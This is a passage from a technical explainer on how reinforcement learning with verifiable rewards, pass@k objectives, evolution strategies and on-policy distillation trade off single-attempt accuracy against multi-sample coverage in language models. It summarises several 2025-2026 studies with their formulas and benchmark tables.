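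In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, training mostly selected among strategies that a model already had. The researchers first taught models to solve short arithmetic problems by reasoning forwards, backwards or in either direction. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on longer problems of six to nine steps. The forward-only models levelled off at about 60% accuracy and the backward-only models at about 50%, and each improved almost only on the kind of problem that suited its strategy. The models taught both strategies did better because training could select the right one for each kind of problem.

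### Gains hidden by larger losses

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks which problems a model becomes able or unable to solve as training continues. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training problems, with eight answers per problem in each pass. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training. But more problems went from solvable to unsolvable, so total coverage fell.

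Luck could account for some of those gains. A model with p = 0.002 on a problem has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row, and could then solve it in the next 256 attempts without any learning. A second experiment is more convincing. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight answers had failed, its coverage at 256 samples rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Unlike GRPO, their training method learns from such batches, by making the sampled wrong answers less likely. Training only on problems with more successes could lower coverage, and the decline grew with the success rate.

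Their explanation is that most updates go to problems the model can already solve given enough attempts. If one answer in eight is correct (p is about 1/8), the model is practically certain to solve the problem in 256 attempts. Further updates can't raise coverage on that problem, but they still concentrate the model's output on fewer solutions. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average single-sample accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage at 256 samples fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

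Liu is much more pessimistic, concluding that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model solves, only trade some for others. Liu treats a model as choosing among a fixed set of strategies. If each strategy solves some problem that no other strategy can, using one more often means using another less often, so any gain lowers the success rate on some problem. If the losses also fall on the hardest problems in a particular way, the base model must eventually overtake the trained one.

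The first assumption is very strong because it rules out strategies that never work. If a model sometimes uses such a strategy, training can shift that probability to useful strategies without losing anything. The theorem also assumes that the model never gets better at carrying out a strategy. Under these assumptions, a trade-off is unavoidable, but experiments are needed to determine whether real training satisfies them.

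Coverage can rise even when a model uses a narrower range of approaches. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, a model used fewer approaches after RLVR but covered more olympiad problems with 32 samples.

Part of the remaining dispute is about what it means for a base model to be able to solve a problem. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so it could produce nearly any solution given enough samples. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce one. To be useful, a solution has to turn up within a practical number of samples, and training can make this more likely for some problems and less likely for others. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't establish how much coverage the largest reasoning models lose.

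### Training less on solved problems

If the damage comes from training on solved problems, the simplest fix is to stop training earlier. Chen and colleagues tried this with a method that already reduces the reward for correct answers. Stopping after five passes instead of 20 raised the model's coverage on Minerva from 77.9% to 79.4%, still below the base model's 80.9%, but lowered its single-attempt accuracy from 38.9% to 36.0%.

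They also developed Bayesian Boundary Gating, which weights each problem by how much a higher p would probably add to its coverage. Their main experiments set k to 16 for this calculation. By their formula, a problem with no successes in eight attempts gets a weight of 6.0, one with a single success gets 2.1, and one with two gets 0.7. Problems with four or more successes get no updates, which limits how confident the model becomes in solutions it already finds easily.

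| Training | MATH-500, 1 sample | MATH-500, 256 samples | AIME 2025, 1 sample | AIME 2025, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Gating | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

Gating kept most of the single-attempt gain on both tests. The ten-point rise in AIME coverage is only three problems. On OlympiadBench, gating matched the base model's coverage of 78.5%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 68.7%. All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set.

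### Rewarding a set of answers

Ordinary RLVR rewards each answer separately, so it aims to raise the average p. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, train for coverage directly. Their objective is the average over all training problems of:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Since p is unknown, the model writes n answers to each problem, of which c are correct. The rewards are:

correct answer: k/n

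wrong answer: (k/n) × [1 − C(n − 1 − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)]

A group of k answers succeeds if it includes a correct one, so a wrong answer earns credit in proportion to how often it would share a group with a correct one. *RSPO* (2025), a paper on a related method, calls this "hitchhiking". The term in brackets is the chance that k − 1 of the other answers, picked at random, include a correct one.

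With four answers and k = 2, a correct answer earns 0.5. A wrong one earns 0.17 if one of the four is correct, 0.33 if two are, and 0.5 if three are. In the last case, every pair contains a correct answer, so training no longer favours correct answers over wrong ones. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) equivalently describes the method as multiplying the usual update for a correct answer by the chance that the other k − 1 answers are all wrong.

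Walder and Karkhanis trained three models, with 16 answers per problem, and tested them on new problems. For the two larger models, the table compares ordinary training with training for k = 8:

| Model and task | 1 sample | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, MATH | 22.2% → 20.7% | 42.6% → 48.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 51.2% → 48.6% | 56.8% → 61.9% |
| Gemma2-9B, programming | 37.7% → 35.8% | 61.0% → 71.9% |
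| Llama-3.1-8B, programming | 67.4% → 63.6% | 72.8% → 79.3% |

Compared with ordinary training, coverage at 16 samples rose by five to eleven points, and single-attempt accuracy fell by two to four. The comparisons don't include the base models or go beyond 16 samples, so they don't establish that the method prevents the losses that Yue and colleagues found at hundreds of samples.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains why training for coverage can lower single-attempt accuracy. For any one problem, raising p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, improves both measures. But a small increase in p adds k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times as much to coverage over k attempts as to single-attempt accuracy. At k = 8, that factor is 0.06 for a problem with p = 0.5 and 7.5 for one with p = 0.01, so training for coverage gives the harder problem about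 120 times as much weight. As a result, it will often favor updates that help with hard problems even if they make the model worse at easier ones. Ordinary training tends to favor updates that help with easier problems at the expense of harder ones.

The trade-off between coverage and single-attempt accuracy can be avoided. Walder and Karkhanis trained for k = 8 during the first 1,500 steps, then switched to k = 1. Coverage was higher than with ordinary training, and single-attempt accuracy was at least as high. On an easy set of visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, where ordinary training had stalled, training Llama for k = 8 raised single-attempt accuracy from 3% to 30% and coverage at 16 samples from 8% to 43%. More varied attempts probably helped the model find its first successes, which it could then learn from.

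### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies train a model by testing small random changes to its weights. At each step, the program makes several copies of the model, changes each copy's weights differently, and tests them all. It then moves the original model's weights toward the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly. This resembles RandOpt, described earlier, but produces one trained model instead of 50 copies that vote.

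In *Beyond the Best Guess* (August 2026), Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues argue that training with evolution strategies preserves coverage because it favours weights that still work after small random changes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning directly raises the probability of particular successful answers. They compared the two methods on Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning was usually better with one sample, but evolution strategies matched it at about two samples and then led by a growing margin as more were drawn. The base models did not overtake the models trained with evolution strategies at any number of samples tested, up to 128.

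The researchers also counted the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained and lost in each kind of training:

| Benchmark | Evolution strategies | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6 gained, 3 lost | 3 gained, 17 lost |
| OlympiadBench | 56 gained, 15 lost | 33 gained, 49 lost |
| Minerva | 22 gained, 6 lost | 16 gained, 40 lost |

Evolution strategies gained more problems than reinforcement learning on every test, so barely changing the model can't explain why they lost few. The extra coverage also helped without a verifier. With enough samples, majority voting was more accurate after evolution strategies than after reinforcement learning. On two of three benchmarks, majority voting ended up less accurate with the reinforcement-learning model than with the base model.

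All the researchers work at Cognizant AI Lab, which has developed evolution strategies for language models. For the larger models, they compared their own training runs with models published by other groups, so some of the difference may come from the training recipe. They also didn't compare evolution strategies with methods designed to preserve coverage, such as training for pass@k.

### Learning from a teacher

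In distillation, a model called the student learns from a stronger one, the teacher, usually by training on solutions the teacher wrote. These solutions can contain reasoning that the student would rarely produce by itself. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had clearly higher coverage than its base model at every sample size they tested.

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own solutions. At each token, training moves the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher model's. Because the student is trained only on text it has written, it may never encounter a method that the teacher would have used.

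*Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation Through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight student-teacher pairs, each with two training sets. Distillation generally improved the students' single-attempt accuracy. On programming and factual questions, the improvement remained at the largest sample sizes in all 32 comparisons. On the programming benchmark MBPP+, one student gained 2.3 points with one sample and 18.8 points with 512.

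In mathematics, by contrast, distillation improved the student's score with one sample but lowered it with 1,024 in 22 of 32 comparisons. The largest reported reversal was on AIME 2024, where Qwen3-1.7B-Base gained 7.8 points with one sample and lost 16.7 points, or five problems, with 1,024. Several other versions of on-policy distillation also produced reversals.

Ge and colleagues explain these patterns with the same weighting, k(1 − p)^(k − 1). Training can't help a given problem at one sample size and hurt it at another, because its p either rises or falls. A reversal happens when the gains are mostly on problems that the student already solved fairly often and the losses are on ones it rarely solved. Suppose every problem that improves starts with a success rate of at least a, and every problem that gets worse starts at no more than b, which is lower than a. A reversal by k samples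 is certain if:

1 < total gain in p / total loss in p < ((1 − b) / (1 − a))^(k − 1)

In the example at the start of this section, the gain is 0.4 and the loss is 0.01, a ratio of 40. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the right side of the condition first exceeds 40 at k = 7. The reversal came earlier, at k = 5, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Training can reduce a student's coverage even when its teacher is better. Ge and colleagues construct a case in which the teacher is more accurate than the student on every problem, yet a small amount of training raises the student's single-attempt accuracy and lowers its coverage at 1,024 samples. An exact copy of the teacher would be better at every sample size, but the student can get worse at some problems before it matches the teacher.

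The weighting doesn't explain why the losses occurred on hard problems in mathematics but not in programming. Training may have removed lucky guesses, though the study doesn't test this. Three of the four mathematics benchmarks were AIME exams, where 1,024 attempts give a model many chances to guess the right answer, while the programs had to pass tests. Yue and colleagues found reversals in programming after RLVR, so guessing probably isn't the whole explanation.

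The best teacher can also depend on how many answers are sampled. Ge and colleagues devised a score that predicts, before training, which of two teachers will be better for a given number of samples. The score compares how strongly each teacher favors the student's correct answers over its wrong ones, and gives more weight to the problems that matter most at that number of samples. In 148 of 177 comparisons, the teacher with the better score produced the student with higher coverage.
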